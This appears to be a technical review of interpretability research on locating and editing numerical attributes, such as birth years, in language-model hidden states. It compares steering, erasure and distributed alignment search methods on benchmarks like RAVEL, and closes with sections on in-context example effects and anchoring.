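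Samanta and colleagues also measured this damage in small networks that represent 16 features in four coordinates. In 30 of them, features A and B pointed in opposite directions. *LEACE* reduced the detection of B to chance, but raised the error on A from 0.020 to 0.044. Scaling down only the weights that produce the B output left A unchanged. The equivalent in a language model would be to edit at the end of a question that asks for only one year. That avoids the conflict, but it changes only one answer, not the representation of Popper.

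When the unwanted attribute correlated strongly with the wanted one, SPLICE tended to preserve accuracy better than earlier erasure methods, both on biographies and on toxic text in several languages. It also did less harm to most of the tested language models' ability to tell whom a pronoun refers to. The attributes were social and stylistic, and preserving a covariance is not guaranteed to preserve performance.

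### Methods for steering several behaviours

Most recent separation methods aim to move a model towards several behaviours at once without one edit undoing another. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) gives each behaviour its own coordinate. *Adaptive Multi-Subspace Representation Steering for Attribute Alignment in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MSRS, which trains edits in a mixture of shared and separate subspaces. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) rotates the hidden state instead of adding vectors. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) splits a direction into components and removes the unwanted ones.

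| Study | Models | Attributes | Compared with | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ogasawara and colleagues | Llama 2 7B Chat, with a check on Qwen3 8B | Power-seeking, wealth-seeking, coordination with other AIs, corrigibility, short-sightedness, sycophancy, warmth | Plain addition | How much one trait's score varies with the strength of another edit |
| Jiang and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen2 7B, Mistral 7B | Truthfulness, social bias, instruction-following, refusal, helpfulness, coherence, verbosity | Examples in the prompt, three steering methods, two trained methods | Task scores, and the fall from each attribute's peak as the number of attributes grows |
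| Ghasemi and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B | Five tones and five personality traits | Plain addition, and steering with a trained classifier | A gain that is positive only if every targeted attribute improves |
| Hiramatsu and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B | Medical topics and safety-related content | The undivided direction | Consistency of the effect across prompts |

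All of these attributes are behaviours, styles or topics. Each method would need changes before it could separate two years.

**Orthogonal parametrized steering.** Ogasawara and colleagues first replace the usual additive edit with one that sets a position. For a direction u and a target position t, the edited state is h + (t − u·h)u, so every hidden state ends up at t wherever it started. That is attractive for numbers, where the aim is often a particular value. But with two overlapping directions, setting the second position disturbs the first. Suppose both positions start at 0, both targets are 1, and the cosine is 0.6. Setting the first and then the second gives positions of 1.24 and 1, and the reverse order gives 1 and 1.24. (Fixed additions don't have this problem, since their sum is the same in either order.)

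The remedy is to write the relevant part of the hidden state as z₁u₁ + z₂u₂ and set the coefficients z₁ and z₂, which can be changed independently. Researchers tested this on ten pairs of closely related traits, with an average cosine of 0.76. For each pair, they measured the standard deviation of one trait's score as the strength of the other edit changed. Plain addition gave an average of 1.51. Setting positions in sequence gave 0.98 for the trait set first and 0.36 for the trait set last, while the new coordinates gave 0.83 in either order. The new coordinates therefore make the order irrelevant, but they don't reduce average interference compared with setting positions in sequence, which averages 0.67.

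The coordinates would not stop a birth-year edit from changing the death year either, because changing z₁ still moves the hidden state along u₁. If u₁ is the fitted birth-year direction from the hypothetical model, the death year moves 96% as far as the birth year, even though the coordinate labelled "death year" does not change.

**Shared and separate subspaces.** MSRS starts from the average hidden state for each attribute:

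1. Find the main directions that these averages have in common, using singular value decomposition. The leading directions that account for at least 60% of the total singular values form the shared subspace.
2. Go through the attributes in turn. From the hidden states for each, subtract whatever lies in the shared subspace or in the separate subspaces of earlier attributes, and keep the leading directions of the remainder.
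3. Train an edit that starts from these subspaces, together with a small network that decides how much each one contributes for a given hidden state.

Order matters in step 2 because later attributes get only what earlier ones leave. In Llama 3 8B, MSRS raised a truthfulness score from 27.5 to 34.9 and accuracy on a test of social bias from 0.608 to 0.645. An older steering method reached 36.5 on truthfulness but only 0.612 on the bias test. The evidence that separation itself helps is more mixed. Compared with training everything in one common space, the default version raised an average truthfulness score from 39.6 to 42.5 and left bias accuracy at 0.637. Performance peaked with two or three attributes. With nine or ten, some attributes did the same as or worse than in the unedited model.

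When the attribute is a year, step 1 would discard the relevant information. Averaging the hidden states for everyone's birth year cancels the difference between early and late births, so the shared subspace may not contain the direction along which years vary. Step 2, like PCA, does not use the number to be predicted. One could use PLS directions in both steps, but this risks the mixing described above.

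Jiang and colleagues also tested MSRS on mixed training data by adding coherence examples to helpfulness examples. Performance held up until the coherence examples made up about 55% of the data, then dropped sharply at around 61%. Birth years are a harder case because every person with a birth year and a death year is an example of both attributes.

**Joint rotation.** ORBIT takes two directions per attribute, one for the average difference between contrasting examples and one for the largest remaining variation, and combines them into one subspace. It then splits the hidden state into a part h_in inside the subspace and a part h_⊥ outside it. From the attributes on which the current token points the wrong way, it computes a target direction t of length one, giving more weight to those furthest off. The edited state is

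h′ = ‖h_in‖t + h_⊥

which has the same length as the original. An optional extra step adds a small push towards the attributes that need it most.

ORBIT had a positive gain in all 18 combinations of model, dataset and number of attributes. Its gain for two personality traits in Llama 3.2 3B was 2.32, compared with 0.49 for plain addition. For three tones in the same model, however, ORBIT's gain was only 0.02. The gain is measured only on the targeted attributes, so it doesn't show whether anything else stayed the same.

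The formula has a problem with numerical attributes. The rotation makes the part of the hidden state inside the subspace point along t, which erases its previous position there. If the subspace includes the death-year direction, the edit overwrites Popper's death year, and if it doesn't, nothing protects the death year from overlap. The rotation also turns a state all the way towards "later" or not at all, so it would need an adjustable angle to set a specific year such as 1929.

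Hiramatsu and colleagues pair each hidden state from one set of texts with the most similar one from a contrasting set and subtract. They train a small sparse autoencoder on these differences. This network rebuilds each difference from a few of its 16 components. They then use a language model to help work out what each component does. To remove an unwanted component d of length one from a direction v, they also use orthogonalization, replacing v with v − (v·d)d.

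On medical questions, the components had more consistent effects than the whole direction. The concepts that edits introduced in different answers had an average similarity of 0.33 to 0.46 for the components, compared with 0.14 to 0.21 for the whole direction. In the safety-related data, removing components had a clear effect in some models and layers but little effect in others.

A sparse autoencoder would probably have trouble separating birth year from death year. In most pairs of people, the one born later also died later, so using one component for both years is sparser than using two. The pairing step could be more useful without the autoencoder. If the people in each pair died in the same year but were born decades apart, death year would cancel out of the difference between their representations, but other attributes, such as age at death, would not.

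### A penalty for side effects in the regression

Heinzerling and Inui ask whether a constraint in the regression objective could produce more specific directions. They don't give a formula. The simplest candidate is to choose the unit vector w that maximises

cov(Xw, birth year)² − λ · cov(Xw, death year)²

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. In the hypothetical model, this fails in a familiar way. As λ grows, w approaches b − 0.96d, and the side effect reappears with the opposite sign.

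The penalty should apply to the residual e, the part of the death year that the birth year doesn't predict. In the same model, the covariance of the hidden states with e is proportional to d, so a large penalty on cov(Xw, e)² makes w perpendicular to d and leaves b, the correct direction. The residual is roughly how much longer or shorter than expected a person lived, so the penalty can only work if the hidden states contain that information. If they encode roughly when someone lived but not for how long, the estimate of d will be mostly noise.

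No penalty of this form uses the model's answers. *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models* (Hernandez, Li and Andreas, 2023) demonstrates a penalty on outputs, though for a non-numerical attribute. Its method, REMEDI, learns an edit to the hidden state of a name. For example, it can give John the attribute "plays the oboe", so that "John went to work at" continues with "the concert hall". Training rewards the desired continuation and penalises changes in the predictions for the words between the name and that continuation.

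Adapting this for Popper would mean rewarding 1929 as his birth year and penalising changes to the answer about his death. REMEDI's own penalty covers only the intervening words, so training would need a separate prompt for the question about his death. The penalty could also use a chosen death year instead of the original, which would allow the dates to be consistent when the new birth year makes the original death year impossible.

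### What a test on numbers would have to measure

Two searches of arXiv found no test of such a penalty, or of any other construction described here, on correlated numerical attributes of entities. They may have missed work published elsewhere.

A useful test would apply the same edit at the person's name, ask the model for the birth year and the death year, and report how many years the death-year answer moves for each year of change in the birth-year answer. It should compare methods at strengths that move the birth year equally far, say by 10 years, because an edit that barely moves the birth year will nearly always appear to leave the death year unchanged. It should use people whose birth and death years the model gives correctly before the edit. Some of them should have died young and others lived past 90, because among people with similar lifespans, a direction that tracks birth year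 is nearly impossible to tell apart from one that tracks death year.

Control edits should be the same length as the edits they check, since an isolated edit can be several times as long as a plain one. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) offers a statistical approach to follow, though it studies behaviours rather than numerical attributes. Across three language models, 33–50% of the tested pairs showed a significant side effect, with a median change of 0.20 to 0.25 in the judged score on a four-point scale. Random directions changed the score by only about 0.007, and the smallest effect the design could detect was 0.10 to 0.12. A study of edits to years should also report the smallest shift it could detect.

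Isolation is the right score when the original death year is still possible after the birth year is changed, and for pairs such as elevation and population. For larger changes to a birth year, evaluators should ask the model for the birth year, the death year and the age at death, and check that the three answers agree.

The sign of any side effect that remains after orthogonalizing the first PLS directions would also help explain the original side effect. If moving the birth year later now moves the death year earlier, much of the original effect probably came from how the directions were fitted. If the death year still moves later, but by less, the model's own readouts of the two years probably overlap.

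## Interventions trained to isolate one variable

Orthogonalization can isolate a birth year only if the experimenter already knows which directions the later layers use. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead learns a subspace from the answers the model gives after its hidden states are edited. One version also penalises changes to other answers. In tests, it did fairly well on the coordinates of cities but hardly ever changed a Nobel laureate's birth year to the intended one.

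### Swapping part of a hidden state

DAS relies on interchange interventions, which copy part of a hidden state from one run of the model into another. To give Karl Popper the birth year of Hannah Arendt, who was born in 1906, the procedure would be:

1. Run the model on a question about when Popper was born, and record the hidden state h at the last token of his name in some layer. This question is the base input.
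2. Run the model on a source input that mentions Arendt, and record her hidden state s at the same layer.
3. Rotate both states, which expresses the same information along a new set of axes.
4. Replace the first k coordinates of Popper's rotated state with Arendt's, and leave the others alone.
5. Rotate the result back, and let the remaining layers produce an answer.

If the columns of Q are the k axes whose coordinates change, the last three steps come to

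h′ = h + QQᵀ(s − h)

The experimenter also writes down a causal model, a simple account of the variables that determine the answer, and uses it to work out what the answer should be after each swap. Here the only variable is the birth year, so the answer should change from 1902 to 1906. DAS adjusts Q by gradient descent over many pairs of people to make the intended answers more probable, while keeping the language model's weights fixed.

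Fitting PLS doesn't involve running an edited model, so the fit can't show whether changing activations along its directions affects the output. DAS is trained on the edited model's output, so training would rule out a direction that has no effect. DAS also doesn't require choosing an edit strength, because the difference between the two people's activations sets the size of the change.

In the earlier hypothetical model, the first PLS direction mixed the birth-year direction b with the death-year direction d. A single direction trained on swaps would end up at b, because b is the only direction along which every swap gives exactly the source's birth year.

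However, birth-year answers alone provide a weak training signal. If birth years have a standard deviation of 50 years, two random people are typically born about 70 years apart. A swap along the PLS direction would still land within about 10 years of the source's birth year, because half of the change would come from the difference in birth years and half from the difference in death years, which is usually about as large. But the same swap would move the death year by about 69 years, so asking about the death year shows much more clearly that the direction mixes the two variables.

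### RAVEL and multi-task DAS

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses such questions in both scoring and training. The benchmark covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Four of its 23 attributes are numerical: the latitude and longitude of cities, and the birth year and award year of laureates. The experiments used Llama 2 7B, with 800 cities and 600 laureates whose attributes the model usually got right.

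Each edit gets a cause score and an isolation score, and its overall score is the mean of the two. The cause score is the share of swaps after which the model gives the source's value for the target attribute. The isolation score is the share of swaps after which the model still gives the base's value for another attribute, averaged over all non-target attributes.

Ordinary DAS trains only for cause. Multi-task DAS, which Huang and colleagues introduced, minimises

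L = L_cause(A) + (1/m) Σ L_iso(A*)

where A is the target attribute and the sum runs over the m other attributes A*. Both kinds of loss are cross-entropies, which fall as the intended answer becomes more probable. For a laureate's birth year, the first term rewards the source's year, and the second rewards the base person's own award year, field, gender and country of birth.

Huang and colleagues compared DAS with methods that use other ways to choose what to swap. They tested each method on entities absent from training and, separately, on entities from training in new prompts.

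| Method | What it swaps | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full replacement | The whole hidden state | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| PCA | Principal components that help a classifier | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Autoencoder features that help a classifier | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial probe | A subspace that a classifier depends on | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Binary mask | Single coordinates, chosen by trying swaps | 52.2 | 49.8 |
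| Multi-task binary mask | The same, with the isolation terms | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | A subspace, chosen by trying swaps | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | The same, with the isolation terms | 60.1 | 65.6 |

An edit that did nothing would score nearly 50 on this scale, because it would leave almost every other attribute intact. The sparse autoencoder and the adversarial probe scored about the same, so they were about as good as no edit. The two methods that learned from swaps did better, and the isolation terms improved both.

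### Coordinates and years

The two kinds of number have very different scores, which the averages don't show. This table gives the cause score, then the isolation score, for the numerical attributes. All rows except the last are for new entities.

| Method | Latitude | Longitude | Award year | Birth year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 44.2 / 32.7 | 35.4 / 39.3 | 22.7 / 24.2 | 2.3 / 30.8 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 17.4 / 92.1 | 21.2 / 93.3 | 0.7 / 79.8 | 0.7 / 80.1 |
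| Adversarial probe | 48.2 / 58.1 | 54.0 / 38.2 | 0.3 / 87.3 | 1.0 / 90.3 |
| Binary mask | 59.8 / 45.1 | 57.0 / 44.9 | 0.7 / 91.8 | 0.3 / 98.6 |
| Multi-task binary mask | 55.2 / 59.1 | 54.4 / 59.9 | 19.3 / 40.8 | 2.0 / 70.2 |
| DAS | 63.2 / 52.7 | 56.6 / 50.3 | 5.0 / 57.1 | 2.3 / 72.7 |
| Multi-task DAS | 47.6 / 91.4 | 46.0 / 93.1 | 4.0 / 83.6 | 2.0 / 85.2 |
| Multi-task DAS, new prompts | 57.0 / 88.0 | 62.0 / 89.8 | 27.4 / 80.2 | 12.3 / 83.9 |

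For latitude, the isolation terms raised isolation from 52.7 to 91.4 but lowered cause from 63.2 to 47.6. This is a good result if the aim is to leave other attributes unchanged, although more than half of the edits failed to produce the intended latitude. Multi-task DAS did somewhat better on categorical attributes of cities, scoring 65.6 for cause and 82.7 for isolation on country, and 69.2 for cause and 92.1 for isolation on continent.

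The data contain 145 different birth years, so a cause score of 2% is close to chance. The binary mask has the best overall score for birth year on new entities, with 0.3 for cause and 98.6 for isolation, but it does almost nothing, and an isolation score means little when the edit doesn't change its target. A method with an explicit penalty for side effects has been available since 2024 for laureates' birth and award years, which are a correlated numerical pair much like birth and death years.

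Heinzerling and Inui changed birth years in the same model fairly reliably. Their results differ from RAVEL's partly because they gave credit for any steady increase, while RAVEL requires an exact match to the source's birth year. Under RAVEL's scoring, an edit that moves a laureate's birth year from 1918 to 1940 fails if the source was born in 1943, even though it covers most of the distance.

Where the edit is made probably matters too. Huang and colleagues edited laureates at one token in layer 7 of 32, a suitable depth for birth years, but Heinzerling and Inui edited up to four tokens in five layers at once. The PCA row suggests that one token isn't enough. PCA usually did best when it swapped as many components as possible, and for new laureates its swaps transferred the country of birth 70% of the time but the birth year only 2.3%. If exact birth years depend on several tokens of the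 name, swapping a subspace at only the last token can't transfer them.

Another drawback of training on exact years is that it treats 1918 and 1919 as unrelated labels. Linear classifiers at the same layer got 100% of birth years right in new prompts but only 1% right for new people. They had apparently learned to recognise each laureate, which is easy with 600 people and 4,096 coordinates. PLS regression, which uses the order of the years, predicted birth years well in this model. The drop in multi-task DAS from 12.3 on new prompts to 2.0 on new people looks like the same problem. Changing the loss to reward near misses would be simple and might work much better.

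### Pairs that stayed entangled

With ordinary DAS, editing almost any attribute of a city also changed its continent and time zone. For example, swapping the subspace trained for continent gave the city the source city's time zone 62% of the time. The isolation terms removed most of these side effects, but country remained hard to separate from language, and latitude from longitude. These pairs were hard to separate with all five methods that learned from labels or swaps, so the difficulty probably lies more in the hidden states than in any one training objective.

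An average isolation score can hide a failure of this kind. Latitude's score of 91.4 is a mean over five other attributes, including longitude. If the other four had survived every swap, longitude would have survived only 57% of the time.

Latitude and longitude may stay entangled because a subspace that encodes the region of the world would affect both. Huang and colleagues chose the pair as weakly correlated attributes with the same range of possible answers, but a rank correlation can miss how one coordinate constrains the other. A longitude of 139 degrees east makes Japan likely, and Japan narrows down the latitude. The subspaces Huang and colleagues tried were large enough to encode region, with 32 to 2,048 dimensions out of 4,096, and the larger ones usually scored better.

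Multi-task DAS isolated at least one attribute better at a deeper layer, with isolation for country rising from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16. The overall score was also highest at layer 16, so the experimenters edited cities at that layer.

### Later benchmarks

RAVEL's published scores come from a 2023 model. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compared similar methods on newer and smaller models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. DAS again did best at locating causal variables, and features from sparse autoencoders were no better than the raw coordinates of the hidden state.

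The four tasks in MIB are completing a sentence with the right person's name, adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits, answering multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and answering school science questions. None of them tests DAS on birth years or populations, so the benchmark strengthens only the general case for the method. MIB also has a private test set, and its examples for the first task use names that appear nowhere in the public data. Like RAVEL's split by entity, this guards against subspaces that fit only the training examples.

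*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) turned RAVEL into a test for sparse autoencoders. The test uses a trained mask to select which autoencoder features to copy from one city to another. The paper's example is again Paris, Japan and French, so it concerns country and language, one of the two pairs that stayed entangled in Llama 2 7B.

Of the seven types of autoencoder that Karvonen and colleagues trained, the Matryoshka type scored best on this test. It learns nested sets of features, each of which has to reconstruct the hidden state by itself. The ranking could help someone choose an autoencoder for separating attributes, but a good result on country and language is weak evidence that an autoencoder can separate two years, which are the same kind of attribute and differ only in value.

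### Comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m

DAS can also help to decide between explanations of how a model reaches an answer. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked models questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" A model could convert both lengths to metres and compare them. It could also compare the numbers and the units separately, then combine the results. If r₁ and r₂ are the numbers and s₁ and s₂ the sizes of the units, the first quantity is larger when

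(log r₁ − log r₂) + (log s₁ − log s₂) > 0

In the example, the number difference is 1.96 and the unit difference is −2, so 1.2 m wins by a small margin.

The researchers tested four causal models that give the same answer to an ordinary question and differ only in what they predict will happen after a swap.

| Variables in the causal model | Dimensions per variable |
|---|---|
| Number difference, unit difference | 512 |
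| First quantity and second quantity, each on a common scale | 512 |
| Number difference, first unit, second unit | 341 |
| First number, first unit, second number, second unit | 256 |

Each variable has its own block of coordinates and its own source question. Suppose the base question compares 8 m with 2 m, the number difference comes from "300 cm or 2 m" (2.18), and the unit difference comes from "5 m or 9 km" (−3). The sum is −0.82, so after the swap the model should choose the second quantity, 2 m, even though 8 m is larger.

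Sasaki and colleagues trained each version on 20,000 interventions and tested it on 1,000 others. Half of the interventions should have changed the answer and half should not, so guessing would score 0.5. In Qwen3 4B, with edits at the last token of the second unit, the version with two differences scored as follows for three random seeds:

| Layer | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
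| 8 | 0.876 | 0.883 |
| 12 | 0.893 | 0.916 |
| 16 | 0.928 | 0.945 |
| 20 | 0.917 | 0.955 |

The other three causal models scored above chance but below this one at every reported layer. The order was generally the same in larger Qwen3 models and in Olmo 3, and it held when the total number of dimensions varied from 256 to 2,048.

The comparison with the two converted quantities is the fairest, because both versions use two sources and blocks of equal size. The versions with three and four variables combine more sources in smaller blocks, which could lower their scores even if their variables were right.

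The test also checks whether the two blocks are isolated from each other, because the two differences come from separate questions and the swap fails if the number block also carries its own unit difference. Accuracy above 0.9 means that the blocks are at least largely separate, but together they take up 1,024 of the 2,560 dimensions in Qwen3 4B's hidden state. After the swap, the model is asked only which quantity is larger. Editing the number difference might also change its answer if it were asked to repeat the first number.

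The swaps also don't show that the model combines the two differences by rough heuristics, as the study's title suggests. Their intended answers came from adding the differences exactly, which is equivalent to the correct rule. The evidence for heuristics comes from regressions that predict how strongly the model prefers one answer. The exact margin between the quantities gave an R² of 0.690, while the signs of the two differences alone gave 0.817. Among near ties, the values were 0.022 and 0.763. Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't uniquely identify the model's mechanism.

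### The digit due now and the digit due next

*Beyond the Readout* uses DAS to divide a single number into a part that sets the next digit and a part that doesn't. In the main experiments, Gemma 4 12B adds or subtracts numbers with results from 0 to 99, and the problem appears either as text or as a picture of text.

DAS finds a 22-dimensional subspace at layer 43 of 48, at the last token before the answer. Swapping this subspace makes the model write the source's complete answer in 69% to 86% of cases, depending on the task. The researchers use a random 22-dimensional subspace as the baseline when they compare subspaces between tasks.

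The division uses the model's output weights. The model chooses a token by comparing its final hidden state with an output vector for each token in its vocabulary, including the ten digits. Once the mean of the ten digit vectors is subtracted from each of them, nine dimensions are enough to tell the digits apart. The researchers rotate the 22 axes so that nine contain all the overlap with these centered vectors. The other 13, which the paper calls latent, are exactly orthogonal to the centered vectors, so an edit in those 13 dimensions has no direct effect on the choice of digit.

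Removing the digit directions from the subspace for text addition lowered the success of full swaps from 0.826 to 0.008. Removing nine random dimensions lowered it only to 0.634, so the loss comes from those particular directions.

In the main test, the two parts come from different numbers. For example, a problem might have the answer 31, and the two sources might have the answers 52 and 57.

| Digit part from | Latent part from | What the model writes |
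|---|---|---|
| 52 | 52 | 52 in 79.9% of cases |
| 52 | 57 | 57 in 69.2% of cases, 52 in 3.7% |
| 52 | An unrelated number | 57 in 8.9% of cases |

Both sources begin with 5, and the mismatch barely changed the probability of that digit, which was 0.963 with matched parts and 0.965 with mismatched ones.

The effect appeared at the second digit. In a separate run over 1,536 sets of problems, the researchers supplied the correct first digit, made no further edit, and measured the probabilities for the second. With matched parts, the 2 of 52 had a probability of 0.824 and the 7 of 57 had 0.010. With mismatched parts, the 2 fell to 0.040 and the 7 rose to 0.737. In 77.6% of cases, the digit from the latent part's source became the most probable.

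Editing the digit part alone left the second digit undecided, with probabilities of 0.132 and 0.087. An edit made where the model writes the year therefore has to change more than the directions that select the next digit, or only the start of the year will come out as intended.

The swaps show that the latent part controls the second digit, but it is less clear that it controls the whole number. When the sources were 52 and 67, the mismatched edit produced 57 in 51.6% of cases, with the 5 coming from the digit part and the 7 from the latent part.

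The latent part contains more than that digit. After aligning it between tasks, the researchers picked the right number from 20 candidates 75.5% of the time, testing on numbers they had left out of the alignment. Guessing from the last digit alone would succeed a little under half the time. A random subspace of the same size, also orthogonal to the digit outputs, gave 38.3%, and shuffled labels gave 5.2%, about chance.

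The subspaces also depended on how the problem was presented. A subspace trained on text and used on images, or the reverse, recovered on average 53.2% of the effect of one trained for the task itself. Rotating and rescaling the transferred subspace raised this to 91.4%. By analogy, a birth-year subspace trained on short questions might work poorly in a biography, even if the model represents the year in much the same way in both.

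### When a swap works for the wrong reason

Intervening on a trained subspace can produce the intended answers even if the subspace isn't a variable the model normally uses. Suppose one coordinate of the hidden state, r, records the birth year, but no later layer uses it. Another coordinate, o, has the same value for every person, but increasing it would cause a later layer to raise the year in the answer. The model normally gets birth years from somewhere else.

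DAS could learn the diagonal between r and o. A swap along it adds half of the difference in r to o, and the later layer responds to the new value of o. The answer then depends on the source's birth year, even though neither coordinate affected the model's original answer.

Testing on new people wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the trick works for them as well, but swapping r and o separately would. No layer uses r, and o is the same in both people, so neither swap would have any effect. A subspace whose parts have no effect alone but a large effect together is therefore suspect, unless there is another explanation, such as an answer that takes several tokens to write.

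Limiting the search also helps. *Beyond the Readout* starts its training inside the principal components that account for 90% of the variation in hidden states. This initially excludes a constant coordinate like o, although training may bring it back in. A large subspace can more easily include such a coordinate by accident, which is a reason for caution about the 512-dimensional blocks in the quantity study.

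Held-out tests address a different failure, in which the subspace memorises its training examples. Testing on new prompts and new people shows whether the edit depends on particular wordings or names. For numbers, one could also leave a range of values out of training, such as birth years in the 1920s, and check whether swaps still produce years in that decade. Success would be good evidence that the subspace works as a scale and not as a list of known years. *Beyond the Readout* provides only a partial test of this, because it excluded its 20 held-out numbers from the alignment between tasks but not from the training of the subspaces.

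### From parts of a number to two facts

Separating 52 into its digits is easier than separating a birth year from a death year. The model's weights contain the output vectors for the digits, so the researchers could calculate which directions affect the digit the model is about to produce. There is no comparable way to identify what later layers read from a person's name. The model also uses the two digits at different steps, which helps tell their effects apart. And every first digit occurs with every second digit, whereas most combinations of birth and death year never occur.

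The quantity study is closer to the problem because a number and a unit both contribute to one answer. But both appear in the prompt, and the experimenters could pair any number with any unit when writing the questions. A model has to recall birth and death years, however, from training, where they came in fixed pairs.

Multi-task DAS can train on people whose birth and death years are correlated, because each swap combines one person's birth year with another's death year, creating combinations that are missing from the data. Some of these combinations are impossible. If birth years have a standard deviation of 50 years, and lifespans average 70 years with a standard deviation of 15, about 40% of random pairs would produce someone who died before being born or lived past 122. The experimenter would have to leave those pairs out or change the intended death year too.

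## Shifts caused by other numbers in the prompt

Even without an edit, other numbers in the prompt can shift a model's answer. Takagi and colleagues measured these context-driven shifts in answers and hidden states, and a few studies of anchoring have traced where inside a model a stray number takes effect. Correcting the hidden states remains almost untested. It also has a problem that editing a birth year doesn't, because the other numbers may be useful evidence, in which case the shifted answer is better.

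### Answers that follow the examples

Takagi and colleagues asked each of their four models 1,000 questions about each of six attributes: birth year, death year, start of work, area, elevation and population. They placed k solved examples about other entities before each question. They calculated the partial rank correlation between the model's answer and the mean answer in the examples, controlling for the true answer.

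The correlation rose with k in all four models and was consistently higher in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B than in their larger counterparts. Removing the line breaks between examples or sorting the examples by value made no systematic difference.

This correlation measures how much of the model's remaining error follows the examples, not how far the answer moves. It is about 0.71 whether the shifts and the unrelated errors each have a standard deviation of 5 years or 0.5 years. This makes the comparison between model sizes more convincing. Larger models presumably make smaller unrelated errors, so their correlation would have been higher if the shifts had stayed the same size. It was lower, so the shifts must have shrunk proportionally more than the other errors.

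### From the examples to the represented number

Takagi and colleagues tested whether the examples also change the number inside the model. They used prompts with eight examples and applied PLS probes at the final question mark. They correlated the probe's estimate with the mean of the examples and with the model's answer, again holding the true answer fixed.

In the Llama models, the represented number's correlation with the examples rose in the early layers, peaked around the middle and then declined. In the Qwen models, it dropped at first, then rose more slowly and peaked a second time in late layers. The represented number correlated less with the answer than with the examples, and this gap was wider in larger models. Takagi and colleagues conclude that the examples temporarily disturb the represented number, and that larger models are better at retrieving the memorised fact anyway.

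By the last question mark, attention may instead have gathered a summary of the example answers alongside the model's estimate for the place in question. A probe fitted to questions without examples could pick up both. Later layers of a larger model might then never use the summary for the answer, so there would be no disturbance to overcome. Takagi and colleagues found that fewer PLS dimensions capture the effect of the examples than capture the attribute, which fits either account. To decide between them, one could take two prompts with the same question but different examples, swap only the contents of the small subspace that captures the examples' effect, and see whether the answers swap too. If they don't, removing those contents won't correct anything.

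### How irrelevant the examples are

Takagi and colleagues describe the numbers in their examples as irrelevant, but in the prompt about Sapporo, all four examples and the final question ask about area. None of the questions names a unit. One example gives the area of Anaheim as 131, which is correct in square kilometres but not in square miles (about 51), so the examples indicate which unit to use. They also suggest that the prompt concerns places of a certain size. This is badly misleading for Sapporo, which covers about 1,121 square kilometres, but nothing in the prompt shows that.

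Even an ideal estimator would follow such examples to some extent. Suppose the model's memory of a quantity has a typical error of σ. Suppose also that the answers in the examples scatter around a common mean with standard deviation τ, and that the target belongs to the same group. The best estimate is then

(1 − w) · memory + w · mean of the examples

where

w = σ² / (σ² + τ²(1 + 1/k))

If σ and τ are equal, the weight w on the examples rises from 0.33 with one example to 0.47 with eight. If the model's memory is four times as accurate, the weight with eight examples is only 0.05. A model that used the examples sensibly would therefore show both of the trends that Takagi and colleagues found. It would also show a smaller effect they report, a slightly lower correlation when the example answers were more diverse. They attribute this to the smaller differences between the means of different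 prompts, but more diverse answers also mean a larger τ, which lowers w.

The trends alone can't show that the model is making a mistake. That would require comparing its accuracy with and without the examples, on questions that state the unit.

### Anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency of an estimate to move towards a number that came before it, even an arbitrary one. In an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people saw a number and then guessed what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median guess was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

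In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) adapted the human experiment for six small models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2 7B, using prompts about other groups of countries. He calculated each prompt's expected answer from the probabilities the model gave to every answer from 0% to 100%. Replacing 10 with 65 in the prompt raised the expected answer by 7.17 points in the median model, compared with 20 points in people.

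Valencia-Clavijo also divided each prompt into four parts and measured how much the anchor contributed to an answer's log-probability. The calculation removes parts in every possible combination and averages the change in log-probability when the anchor is restored. This average, a Banzhaf value, often did not match the model's behaviour. In GPT-Neo 125M, the high anchor usually raised the expected answer but made a smaller contribution than the low anchor.

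Valencia-Clavijo averaged the contributions over all 101 possible answers, which probably explains part of this. An anchor that made every percentage equally more likely, perhaps by making a percentage seem like the right kind of reply, would raise that average without moving the expected value.

Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, tested two forms of anchoring. In the first, the model has to say whether the number of fjords in Norway is higher or lower than 2,500 before it estimates the number. In the second, the prompt contains an unrelated statement, such as "The slot machine stopped on 114", and then asks for the weight of a pelican. For the first form, they measured the effect of a high and a low anchor with

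anchor index = |(median answer after high anchor − median answer after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)|

People typically score 0.4 to 0.6 on the index, and the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.39 and 0.46. A question counted as anchored if the difference was statistically significant and the index exceeded 0.4. Under a separate criterion for unrelated numbers, 22% to 61% of the 100 questions counted as anchored, depending on the model.

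However, the anchors in the first form are informative, because they lie between half and twice the true value, and the researchers chose questions that models were unlikely to know. For example, avocado farming uses about 6.9 billion cubic metres of water a year, and the anchors were 3.65 and 10.85 billion. A model whose own guess was ten times too high would get closer to the truth by moving towards either anchor.

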